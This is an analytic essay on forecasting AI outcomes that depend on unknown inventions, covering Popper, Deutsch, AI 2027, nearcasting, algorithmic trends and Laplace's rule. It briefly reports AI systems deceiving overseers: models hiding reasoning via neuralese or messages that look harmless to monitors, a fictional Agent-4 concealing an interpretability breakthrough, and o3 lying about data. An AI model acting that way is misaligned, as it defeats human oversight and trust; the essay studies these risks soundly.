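Popper's argument rules out only forecasts of what a new idea will be. Other forecasts may be wrong, but they don't require knowledge that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster could reasonably be 70% sure that something will do the job neuralese does in *AI 2027*, and only 5% sure that it will be neuralese.

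### Endpoints without routes

Some people claim to know where events will end without knowing how they will get there. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, made this claim for Marxism. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) reports that Bukharin thought social scientists could predict the direction of change but not its timing, because they didn't know how fast social processes run. Mises Wire points out that Popper's argument leaves room for this. Even if nobody can know every important future development, somebody might know one of them, such as the collapse of capitalism.

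Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a similar claim about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. A novice playing against the best chess program can predict who will win, but not which moves the program will make. They think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but very hard to say how.

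The ice cube is an easy case because almost all the paths its molecules could take end in the same state. An invention matters to a forecast like this only if it makes a different outcome possible. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave an example in which perhaps no invention could do that. The commenter argued that Malthus was wrong about the centuries just after him but will probably be right eventually, because a population can grow exponentially and the resources within its reach can't.

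Nothing travels faster than light, so the region people can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light. After t years, the sphere's volume is growing at a rate of 3/t per year. This rate falls below 1% a year after 300 years, so a population that kept growing by 1% a year would eventually outgrow the sphere. (Deutsch disputes even this, using the way time slows down at high speeds.) Malthus's own forecast failed because farming improved, but better farming cannot remove a limit set by the speed of light.

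It is doubtful that AI is like the ice cube in this respect. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence *with anything like present techniques and present understanding*. Popper allowed conditional predictions of this kind, and this one may well be true. But the condition holds knowledge fixed. A forecast of what will happen must also assume that nobody will find much better techniques or reach a much better understanding first, which is a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons for this assumption, including that work on safety is far behind and that a failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it, but the ice cube and the chess game don't support it. The novice who is sure to lose is already playing, whereas much of the disagreement about AI is over what people might invent before anyone builds superintelligence.

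A forecast could also change the endpoint by giving people new knowledge. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was wrong with their system and change it enough to avoid a revolution. A book that predicts the end of the world may also change what its readers do, and Yudkowsky and Soares presumably wrote theirs partly for that reason.

### Deutsch on prophecy and probability

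Deutsch takes Popper's argument further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in his talks. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which attempts to state what nobody can yet know. A good explanation is one whose details are hard to change without losing its ability to explain. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, but even this prediction holds only if nobody learns how to move Mars and decides to do it. Deutsch told Walker that we have good reason to think moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition. The atmosphere is different because human knowledge is already changing it.

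Deutsch himself doesn't always meet this demanding standard. When Walker reminded him that his book talks about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, he replied that if he had put a number of years on it, it was a prophecy and he had been wrong to write it. His defensible claim was that no known law of physics or biology limits how long people can live.

Deutsch's example of a good forecast is an essay by the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, who argued around 1970 that the Soviet Union wouldn't survive until 1984 and explained why the system couldn't last. He was off by seven years. But he also expected a war with China to bring about the collapse, and that war never happened. His conclusion was roughly right, but part of his explanation was false, and readers in 1970 had no obvious way of telling which part to believe. A rule to trust only good explanations isn't much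 help to someone who has to choose between several plausible ones before the event.

Deutsch also thinks that probability doesn't apply where new knowledge affects the outcome. In Russian roulette, the player knows how many chambers the gun has and how many are loaded. Nobody can list the possible futures of civilisation in this way, since some depend on ideas nobody has had yet. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, in the next hundred years. Deutsch rejects numbers of this kind. He makes an exception for the risk that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth within about a thousand years, because astronomers can calculate it from a good explanation. He thinks nobody can estimate the chance of an impact from outside the solar system.

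Deutsch made his case to the Oxford Transhumanists in March 2011. Several LessWrong readers discussing the talk objected to what he had said about probability. One complained that he treated probability as a property that dice and guns have and people lack. This reader held that probability is how one reasons with incomplete information, so it applies to anything one doesn't fully know about.

Another reader, who had asked Deutsch about insurance companies at the talk, offered a better version of the question. Suppose someone has to bet on a statement but can choose which side to take. One side pays $30 if the statement is true, and the other pays $70 if it is false. Someone who is indifferent between the two must think the statement is 70% likely, because 0.7 × $30 equals 0.3 × $70. By varying the payoffs, one could get a probability from anyone for any statement, including one about future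 inventions.

The bet shows that people who have to act can't avoid behaving as if they had probabilities, but not that the probabilities are any good. Someone who had to bet in 1900 on whether a new source of energy would appear by 1950 would also have produced a number, possibly a worthless one. Deutsch could accept this and still say that the number shouldn't influence anyone else. The best way to find out whether such numbers are any good is to collect many of them and check their calibration, and Deutsch's argument gives no reason not to do so.

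### Why forecasts might lean towards pessimism

Deutsch's most important claim for AI scenarios is that trying to know the unknowable "creates a bias towards pessimism". A forecaster can see today's problems but not the solutions that people will find later. If the forecaster projects those problems forward with only existing solutions, the future will look worse than it turns out to be. Malthus's forecast fits this description quite well, since he saw the population growing but couldn't foresee modern fertilisers.

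David Deutsch's main example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is a prediction the physicist Albert Michelson made in 1894. Speaking at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago, Michelson said that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws. He called the chance that new discoveries would ever replace them "exceedingly remote", and expected future progress to be in the sixth decimal place. Relativity and quantum theory replaced those laws within a few decades. Deutsch argues that Michelson couldn't have judged the expansion of the universe to be an unlikely discovery, because he had no conception of it.

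This is true, but Michelson didn't need any conception of relativity to make a better forecast. He was wrong about whether new laws would replace the old ones, a question he clearly understood, since he answered it explicitly. He could have answered it better by, for example, recalling how often physicists had changed their fundamental laws before. The example is good evidence that experts can badly underestimate what they haven't thought of, but not that they can't estimate it.

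The Michelson example also shows only that a forecaster can expect too little discovery, not that the resulting forecast will be too pessimistic. Some of the physics that Michelson failed to foresee led to nuclear weapons. Nobody in 1894 would have listed nuclear war as a danger, so future problems can be as hard to foresee as future solutions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn in which most balls are white, meaning beneficial, and a black one destroys civilisation. On this view, people who keep drawing will eventually draw a black one. When Walker asked Deutsch about this argument, Deutsch objected that each white ball makes some of the black ones harmless, because fundamental knowledge protects people even against dangers they don't know about yet.

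If Deutsch's objection is right, it no longer follows that civilisation will draw a black ball sooner or later. If each draw has a 1% chance of being black, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving 100 draws and no chance of surviving for ever. Now suppose that each white ball reduces the danger of the next draw by one fiftieth, so that it falls from 1% to 0.98%, then to about 0.96%, and so on. The chance of surviving 100 draws rises to 65%, and the chance of surviving however many draws there are is 61%.

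This depends on whether Deutsch is right that knowledge reduces the danger instead of adding to it. He argues that a little more knowledge of hygiene or farming would have saved many past civilisations, and that none ever destroyed itself by creating too much scientific knowledge. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no civilisation knew enough to destroy itself that way until the twentieth century.

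He told Walker that people who speculated about the future in the nineteenth century were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and that speculation turned pessimistic in the twentieth. This raises another problem for his argument, because both groups had only the knowledge of their own time. If the nineteenth-century group leaned towards optimism, relying on present knowledge can't by itself explain a lean towards pessimism. Only the record of past forecasts can show whether they do lean that way.

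Deutsch's optimism is the claim that people can solve any problem, within the laws of physics, if they create the right knowledge. They may not create it in time. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay comparing his views with those common on LessWrong, explains that he doesn't predict that the best outcome is always the most likely.

### The coherence reply

The LessWrong discussion also addressed the claim about pessimism. One commenter asked how anyone can know that a way of predicting the future errs in a particular direction if the future is unknowable, and what the error is measured against. A reader who knew the book answered that the bias comes from the method, since people imagine the future using today's knowledge, which is less than people will have later.

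A person can tell that a forecast is biased without knowing what will be invented. Suppose a shopkeeper forecasts next month's stock by subtracting expected sales but forgets to add deliveries. Anyone can see that the forecast will be too low, whatever the deliveries contain. Similarly, if a forecast of AI includes new dangers but no new remedies, a reader can expect it to be too gloomy without knowing what the remedies will be. Bias is measured against the average outcome, which a person can have views about without knowing how any particular case will turn out.

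Forecasters can allow for inventions they cannot foresee. One reader pointed out that it is inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects. Forecasters who think their estimates are too pessimistic should adjust them until they no longer know whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic. They can give some probability to a technical solution that nobody has thought of, or to a discovery that makes the whole question irrelevant.

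This follows from the law of total expectation, E[X] = E[E[X | Y]], which means that today's estimate of X must equal the average of the estimates one would have after learning Y, weighted by how likely each result is. For AI, let X be 1 if there is a disaster and 0 if there isn't, so that the expected value of X is the probability of disaster. Let Y be whether anyone makes a certain safety invention in time.

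Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will make an invention that lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A forecast of 60% would be more pessimistic than these beliefs justify. The forecaster should raise the estimate of a good outcome from 40% to 55% without waiting for the invention.

After this correction, the forecaster can still predict which way the estimate will probably move. There is a 70% chance that the invention won't arrive and the estimate of disaster will rise by 15 points, and a 30% chance that it will arrive and the estimate will fall by 35. The expected change is therefore zero, but a perfectly consistent forecaster may still give a slightly higher estimate every year for a long time, and this wouldn't show that the early estimates were too optimistic.

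The law applies to averages, so forecasters can't consistently expect the future to be better than they expect on average. They can still expect it to be better than their mainline scenario, which isn't an average. In this example, the most likely combination is that nobody makes the invention and disaster follows, which has a probability of 42%. The forecaster would therefore write a story that ends in disaster while thinking disaster is slightly less likely than not.

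Deutsch told Walker that he has no quarrel whatsoever with using conditional probabilities correctly, which is all this calculation does. He would, however, reject the 30%. This is a real difficulty, because the law works equally well with any other number. If the chance of the invention is 5%, the chance of disaster is 57.5%, and if it is 70%, the chance of disaster is 25%. Forecasters who start from different numbers can each be consistent, so choosing between them requires a separate way of estimating how likely an unknown invention is.

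Deutsch's claim is still useful as a warning about how people forecast. A forecaster who works out a path step by step may never consider how likely an unknown invention is. If the forecaster then gives a 60% chance of disaster, that is really the chance *if nobody makes such an invention*, and a reader who knows how the forecaster got the number can reasonably expect it to be too high. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether it already accounts for unknown inventions, and might lower it for them a second time. Yudkowsky, for example, has plainly thought about helpful surprises, since he says that avoiding catastrophe would take a positive model violation. A critic who wants to lower his estimate therefore has to argue that he gives such surprises too little weight.

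Leaving the invention out of a forecast has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. A forecaster who omits it for lack of a good estimate and announces 60% gives the same number as someone who is certain that nobody will ever make it.

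## Ways to put an unknown invention into a forecast

When a forecast depends on an invention that nobody has made yet, the forecaster can leave it out, name a likely candidate, extend a trend that past inventions helped produce, or estimate how often such inventions arrive. These methods can give very different answers about the same invention, and forecasters often combine them.

### Leaving it out

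Karnofsky named nearcasting after nowcasting, in which election forecasters estimate who would win if the vote took place today. This is easier than predicting who will win on election day, and he hoped for a similar advantage with AI. His main example, from 2022, is a fictional company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models through something close to trial and error, with people approving or disapproving of the results. Researchers may have found better designs by then, but they haven't replaced this basic approach and still can't say much about what goes on inside a model. Magma can delay a release by 6 to 24 months to work on safety without a less careful competitor overtaking it.

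With these details fixed, Karnofsky can ask practical questions, such as how Magma should spend the extra months. He sees the answers as a starting point, to be adjusted for how the future will probably differ from today. The assumption that the world will be like today's is most accurate if transformative AI arrives within a few years, because researchers will have had little time to replace today's methods. The answers are also most urgently needed in that case, because everyone else will have had little time to prepare.

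As a side effect, the assumption requires very fast change, because the world still looks much as it does today when transformative AI is only a year away. Leaving out the intermediate inventions pushes most of the change into the last few months. Karnofsky names this speed as a key way in which reality will probably differ from his scenario.

How long a nearcast stays useful depends on how often important new methods appear. Suppose one appears every ten years on average, at a constant rate. The chance of going t years without one is e^(−t/10), which is 82% for two years, 37% for ten and 5% for thirty. So a nearcast probably describes the right kind of system if transformative AI is two years away, and almost certainly doesn't if it is thirty years away.

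Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar assumption in 2016. He used the term *prosaic AGI* for artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He said only that the chance of this was above 10%, but he thought alignment researchers should concentrate on this case, partly because they could start immediately.

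The real system might turn out quite different, which would waste the work. Christiano put a bound on this loss. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of the system's design, and the most likely possibility has probability p. Researchers who bet on that possibility now have a chance p of doing useful work, so knowing the answer could make them at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 25%, that is a factor of four, which a long head start could make up for. If there are hundreds of plausible designs and the most likely one has a 1% chance, the factor is 100 and the argument is much less reassuring.

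Christiano's assumption has held up fairly well so far, though this depends on what counts as a qualitatively new idea. He expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. The next year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Companies now train these models to predict text first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. This still fits his definition reasonably well, since it relies on general learning methods with a lot of data and computing power. Yet *AI 2027* gives the switch from game-playing systems to large language models as an example of a paradigm shift. The phrase "fundamentally new methods" is so vague that a forecaster who rules them out can look right for years.

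Christiano also left out only one kind of invention, new designs for AI. He held the design fixed so that researchers could look for new ways to align it, and he described the existing proposals as research projects that nobody yet knew how to turn into code. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every possible approach. A forecaster who borrows his assumption but also holds alignment methods fixed is assuming that the research Christiano recommended will find nothing.

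Nearcasts and prosaic AGI are both conditional, and people tend to forget the condition when they repeat the conclusion. Karnofsky has compared nearcasting to asking where a ship is pointing now, instead of where it will end up. A reader who misses the distinction will mistake a nearcast for a forecast of what will actually happen.

### Naming a stand-in

*AI 2027* uses specific, named inventions in its March 2027 chapter where the real ones are unknown. One is neuralese, which is reasoning in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of text. Today's language models pass information through a fixed number of layers. When a line of reasoning needs more steps in a row than the model has layers, the model has to write out intermediate text and read it back. Neuralese would let it continue reasoning without converting its intermediate results to text. The models in the story also store their long-term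 memories as vectors.

*AI 2027* explains that the drawback of neuralese is slower training. When a company trains an ordinary model on the sentence "This is an example", the model can practise predicting all the words at once, because the text already supplies the words before each one. With neuralese, the model can't start on the next word until it has produced the vector for the last one, so training has to go one word at a time. This makes poor use of chips that are good at doing many calculations at once. *AI 2027* predicts that the problem will matter less as techniques improve and companies do more of their training after the text-prediction stage.

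The chapter's other breakthrough is a training loop that *AI 2027* calls iterated distillation and amplification. Christiano had earlier proposed a loop of this kind as a way to make AI safe. In the story, the loop works on far more than maths and coding because models have become good enough at judging other kinds of work, such as reports. The invention nobody has made yet is therefore a reliable judge of such work, although *AI 2027* names the loop as the invention.

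A stand-in for an unknown invention is easy to defend if the forecast depends only on the job it does. Neuralese's job is to let a model think further before it has to write anything down. *AI 2027* suggests two possible substitutes. One is an artificial language. The other could arise if companies train models to make their English reasoning look nice, and the models then learn to send each other messages that seem harmless to anyone monitoring them. Both substitutes would keep the models' real reasoning hidden from people, as the plot requires. But hiding the reasoning isn't part of neuralese's job, so another invention might do that job and still leave people able to follow what the model was thinking.

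Suppose there is an 80% chance that something will do this job by 2027, and a 60% chance that whatever does it will also hide the model's reasoning. The chance of both is then 48%. The story presents them as a single event, so a reader can't tell whether the team is much more confident of one than the other.

The stand-in also matters more to the ending than to the dates. The team estimated when a superhuman programmer would arrive mainly from the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and from estimates of how much harder real work is than the test. If neuralese never works, the disaster becomes less likely and the "race" ending has a serious problem, but the dates, including 2027, could stay roughly the same.

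The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* needs several safety inventions, some of which are described mainly by their results. OpenBrain's alignment team builds a lie detector by training it on lies that Agent-4 has told. It also discovers that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out what a model's internal calculations mean, and has been hiding the solution. The team removes neuralese from an older model and adds "paraphrasers", which reword the model's reasoning so that it can't easily carry secret messages. The result, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and is still misaligned. OpenBrain then needs a new training method to produce the aligned Safer-2, and later a way for Safer-2 to monitor the much smarter Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

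Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in their notes that some of this is missing. They suspect that AIs about to become superhuman researchers will need more than a rule against training their reasoning to look nice. They think researchers will have developed "or at least explored" stronger techniques by 2027. But the ending needs a technique that works, which is much harder to achieve than exploring one. The notes also describe alignment in early 2028 as a "young pre-paradigmatic field", in which it has long been easy to find an expert who will call almost anything safe.

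The LessWrong post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* argues that the ending also depends on readable AIs being capable enough. It estimates that a superhuman programmer that reasoned in text would need about 5,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, while all the posts on Facebook probably contain about 140 trillion. If so, the first superhuman programmer won't reason in text, and OpenBrain would have to invent an equally capable readable design, which nobody knows how to do.

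The calculation relies on results from 2025, when the best model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. In May 2026, METR, which runs this test, put a newer model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The post's estimate of what text-based models can do therefore looks much too low. But the general point still holds, because nobody has shown that such models can reach the level the slowdown ending needs.

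### Whether neuralese has arrived

By October 2026, no leading company had announced a model that uses neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the growing importance of the later stages of training and the number of researchers working on suitable designs as reasons to expect one. But reasoning in text may be good enough that a model would need a lot of training to do better without it, and customers value being able to read a model's reasoning. The change would also make models harder to check for safety. *What is neuralese?* describes reading their reasoning as one of the few somewhat reliable ways to find out what a model intends.

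Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how close a model is to neuralese. Redwood, an AI safety group, counts the longest chain of calculation that a model can do without passing through readable text. For a standard model this is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *s* + 17),

where *d* is the number of values in the model's internal state and *s* is the length of text it can handle. A model with 100 layers, 16,384 values and a limit of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. If the model reasons in text, this remains the limit however long it thinks, because the chain starts again whenever it writes something. With neuralese, the depth grows with every hidden step, so 10,000 steps would give a depth of 93 million.

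Redwood Research puts every open model that reasons in text at 17,000 or below, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. It describes a switch to hidden reasoning as something companies might do in the future.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the uncertain case. According to Redwood, its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design being a large part of it. Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks the report is probably right but points out that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. He illustrates the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B,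 a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice to get the depth of a 44-layer model without storing more layers.

OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's calculations is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth in the example above gives 18,600, far below 93 million. If the reports are true, Astra performs a little of neuralese's function and may have a little of its side effect.

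A model's written reasoning can also become hard to read without any change to the model's design. Nick Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* discusses the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model produced as it decided to lie about scientific data. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published this reasoning in September 2025, and it includes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions". This is closer to the artificial language that *AI 2027* suggests as a substitute for neuralese than to neuralese itself, although it still consists of English words.

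This makes a stand-in hard to grade. If a company released a model in 2027 that looped through its layers fifty times and wrote garbled notes in between, the team could reasonably claim that this was the kind of invention neuralese stood in for, and a critic could reasonably reply that neuralese itself had never arrived. To avoid this dispute, forecasters would have to state in advance what the invention must do and which of its side effects the story depends on.

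### Extending a trend

A forecaster can extend a trend past the point where anyone knows how to continue it, without naming the invention that would be needed. The chip makers' roadmap did this openly by marking in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach. Engineers called the solid block of red in the later columns of its tables the "red brick wall", but the targets there kept advancing at much the same pace.

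Chipmakers met some of the red targets. Around 2001, the insulating layer inside a transistor was only a few atoms thick and was starting to leak current. In 2007 Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator that worked as well in a thicker layer. Other targets were missed by a wide margin. The 2001 edition of the roadmap projected clock speeds (how many steps a processor takes each second) of almost 7 gigahertz by 2007 and more than 11 by 2010. Faster chips got too hot, and most desktop processors sold in 2010 ran at less than 4 gigahertz. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, so manufacturers used them to put several processors on each chip. A forecaster who extended both trends would have predicted transistor counts well but overestimated speed by a factor of about three.

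Companies also used the roadmap to decide what research to fund, so marking a target in red helped attract the money needed to reach it, an advantage that AI forecasts mostly lack.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on a trend as well as on named inventions. They attribute about half of past AI progress to improved algorithms, including "better ideas and new paradigms". A forecaster who extends this trend allows for some new paradigms without having to name them.

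Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very precisely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 20 if it halved every 14 months, and by a factor of about 4,100 if it halved every 5 months. In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues combined results from many tests into one scale and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier estimates.

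In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the progress. The earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and these accounted for a less than tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

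The team then compared transformers at several sizes with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. Allowing for this, the team could explain a gain of about 6,900 times for the largest models. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers, which were invented in 2017, even though progress over the eleven years looks like a steady trend.

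A gain of 22,000 times over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year. The innovations whose benefits didn't depend on size gave less than 100 times in total, or about 1.5 times a year. A forecaster who extends the faster rate expects either that transformers will keep gaining from more computing power or that someone will invent something about as important. Both are plausible, but a straight line on a chart hides the need to choose between them.

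### The dispute over biology-based timelines

Yudkowsky made a more general attack on this kind of forecast in December 2021. His main target was a report Ajeya Cotra had written the year before for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Karnofsky also worked. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. They ranged from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations, to her estimate for the whole evolution of nervous systems, about 10^41. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years. After adding forecasts of chip prices and spending, she arrived at a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI.

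Yudkowsky called this kind of argument a trick that never works. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to how much the other needs. He also expected people to build powerful AI with some method that didn't exist in 2020, and he saw no reason for such a change to appear as a steady halving of costs. One of his examples was the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 estimate that supercomputers would match the human brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky didn't offer a better date, though he admitted that he seemed to expect powerful AI well before 2050.

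Later models support part of this. According to *AI 2027*, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, about twenty times Cotra's figure for a human childhood, and it knew far more facts than any person but couldn't do most people's jobs. Equal amounts of computation don't produce equal abilities. This counts only slightly against Cotra's forecast because she gave the childhood comparison little weight.

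Karnofsky replied that he valued her report mainly as a rough upper limit. If some amount of computation would be enough even with the methods of 2020, a new method can only bring the date forward, since nobody has to use it. This is a good answer to the question of whether transformative AI is likely this century, but it does much less to defend 2050 as a best guess, because an upper limit should be later than the date one expects.

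Another possible reply is that the trend already includes past changes of method. Nobody expected the transformer either, yet it contributed to the rate that forecasters measure today. Averaging over past surprises to allow for future ones seems sensible, though Gundlach's results suggest that the average depends heavily on a single surprise. If inventions as important as the transformer arrive independently about once a decade, the next decade has a 37% chance of having none, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Even if the trend is right in the long run, progress in any given decade could be far slower or faster. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise date, but a weaker reason to ignore the trend.

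Alignment has no comparable trend to extend, because researchers don't agree on how to measure how much of the problem they have solved. A forecaster can still ask how long they have been working on it.

### Giving it an arrival rate

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. His rule works even if it has never happened. Suppose each year of research has some unknown chance p of producing the invention, and that before looking at the record, every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n years without success, low values of p look more plausible, and the probability density becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p, the chance that the next m years also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

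m/(n + m + 1).

If people have looked for an invention for 20 years and haven't found it, the chance that they will find it in the next 10 is 10/31, or 32%.

But the forecaster could count researcher-years instead. Suppose researchers put 1,000 researcher-years into the problem over the past 20 years and, because the field is growing, will put in 3,000 over the next 10. The same rule then gives 3,000/4,001, or 75%, for the same invention with the same history.

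The size of the unit makes little difference. Counting the 20 years as 240 months gives 120/361, or 33%. The choice between counting time and counting effort matters more, because the rule roughly gives the forecast period's share of the total, past and future. The next 10 years make up a third of the total time but three quarters of the total effort.

Which measure is better depends on whether more researchers would produce the invention sooner. Effort is the natural measure if they can work separately on many different ideas. Time is better if each step has to wait for the last, or if everyone is waiting for something else, such as a more capable model to experiment on. The right measure is probably somewhere in between. If yearly progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and there were 50 researchers in each past year and will be 300 in each future year, the answer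 is about 55%.

The starting date matters too. Someone might date the search for a reliable alignment method from 2000, when Yudkowsky and others founded what is now MIRI, or from 2016, when Christiano was writing and more researchers had begun to take an interest. Starting from 2000 gives a 27% chance of success between 2026 and 2036, while starting from 2016 gives 48%. Oddly, the forecaster who thinks the early work hardly counted ends up more optimistic.

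Laplace's rule also starts out very optimistic, giving a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone using the rule at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field of AI, would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

Tom Davidson tried to correct this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He ignored nearly everything people knew about AI and asked what chance someone should give to human-level AI if they knew little more than when the field began, how much effort had gone into it, and how often similar ambitious research projects succeed. He called the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting estimate that other evidence should then change. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* introduces posts that summarise hundreds of pages of such reports, which he describes as focused almost entirely on forecasting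 a single year.

Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a much lower chance of success in the first trial. If that chance is f, the formula becomes

m/(n + m − 1 + 1/f),

which is the same as Laplace's when f is 1/2. With f at 1 in 300, and 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's original rule would give 20%. Davidson also counted researcher-years and computing power, both of which had been growing quickly, and this raised his central estimate to 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

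Both formulas assume that the invention is possible. Suppose a forecaster using Laplace's rule starts with a 20% suspicion that nobody can ever make it. The rule gives a 1 in 21 chance of 20 failures in a row if the invention is possible, and the failures are certain if it is impossible. After 20 failed years, the suspicion has grown to 84%, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 5%, compared with 32% without the suspicion. For a forecaster who began with f at 1 in 300, the suspicion would rise only from 20% to 21%, because 20 failures are likely on a hard problem even if it can be solved. So how much a forecaster should learn from a record of failure depends on how difficult the problem looked at the start, which can't be determined from the record.

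Another weakness is that both formulas lower the estimated chance of success after every failure. In research, a failed attempt often shows what to try next, and a problem that has resisted twenty years of work may be closer to a solution than one that nobody has tried to solve. An arrival rate is most useful when a forecaster knows nothing about how the work is going, and forecasters should give it less weight as they get better evidence.

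The choice between time and effort matters most when AI does much of the research. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain finds its new training method in about a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would have needed many years to do this on their own. Suppose that means 300 people working for ten years, on a problem with the same 20-year history as in the example. The chance of success in that month is 75% if it depends on effort, but 0.4% if it depends on time. *AI 2040*, also by Kokotajlo's team, allows much more time. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the world spends a cautious decade solving alignment before superintelligence arrives. Ten years would give a 32% chance even if extra effort didn't help.

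## Why the most likely path often ends badly

A forecaster who gives a safety invention a 32% chance of arriving in time will leave it out of a mainline scenario, because it probably won't arrive. This is reasonable when only one invention could prevent the disaster. If there are several candidates, a forecaster who leaves out each unlikely one may describe a disaster that, by their own estimates, probably won't happen.

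### One success among ten

Suppose researchers are trying ten independent routes to safe AI. Each has an 8% chance of working, and one success would be enough. The chance that all ten fail is 0.92^10, or 43%. The chance that one particular route works while the other nine fail is 0.08 × 0.92^9, or 3.8%, and any particular combination with more successes is even less likely. Total failure is therefore the most likely single path, and a writer who follows that path will end the story in disaster, even though the chance that at least one route works is 57%.

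The same thing happens whenever each route is more likely to fail than to work. If each had a 49% chance of working, total failure would still be the most likely combination, with a probability of 0.12%, and the chance that at least one would work would be 99.9%. A reader therefore can't work out the odds from the story's ending alone.

The writer could avoid this by being vaguer. "Somebody finds a method that works" has a probability of 57%, which makes it more likely than total failure. But a detailed story has to say what the researchers found, and naming it lowers the probability to 3.8%. The writer doesn't have to be this specific about a disaster, because all ten routes can fail in the story without an explanation.

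This breaks the rule that the paths should be equally detailed. Suppose each route could fail in twelve equally likely ways, and the writer had to specify which. Each way of failing would have a probability of 7.7%, slightly below the 8% for success, so the most likely path would, absurdly, be the one in which all ten routes work. A mainline scenario can therefore look bleak partly because it describes success more precisely than failure.

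The 57% also depends on the routes being independent, which they probably aren't. Several might rely on reading a model's reasoning, for example, and would fail together if models stopped reasoning in text. Suppose that in half of possible worlds each route has a 16% chance, and in the other half alignment is so hard that none can work. Each route still has an 8% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 83% in the first half and zero in the second, which averages 41%.

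The chance of success would be 8% if the ten routes always worked or failed together, and 80% if no two could both work. Someone who has estimated each route at 8% therefore knows very little about the overall odds until they also consider what the routes have in common.

Correlation also affects how much a forecaster should learn from failure. If the routes are independent and five have failed, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the other five will work. In the example with two kinds of world, five failures raise the chance of being in the hopeless half from 50% to 71%, and the chance that at least one of the remaining five will work is only 17%.

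People are bad at this kind of estimate even when they know the numbers. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. They preferred betting on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. But they preferred that single draw to betting on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). They seem to have judged each bet largely by the chance of red on any one draw. Someone looking at ten routes with an 8% chance each could easily make the same mistake and feel that the situation is hopeless.

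### What has to go right

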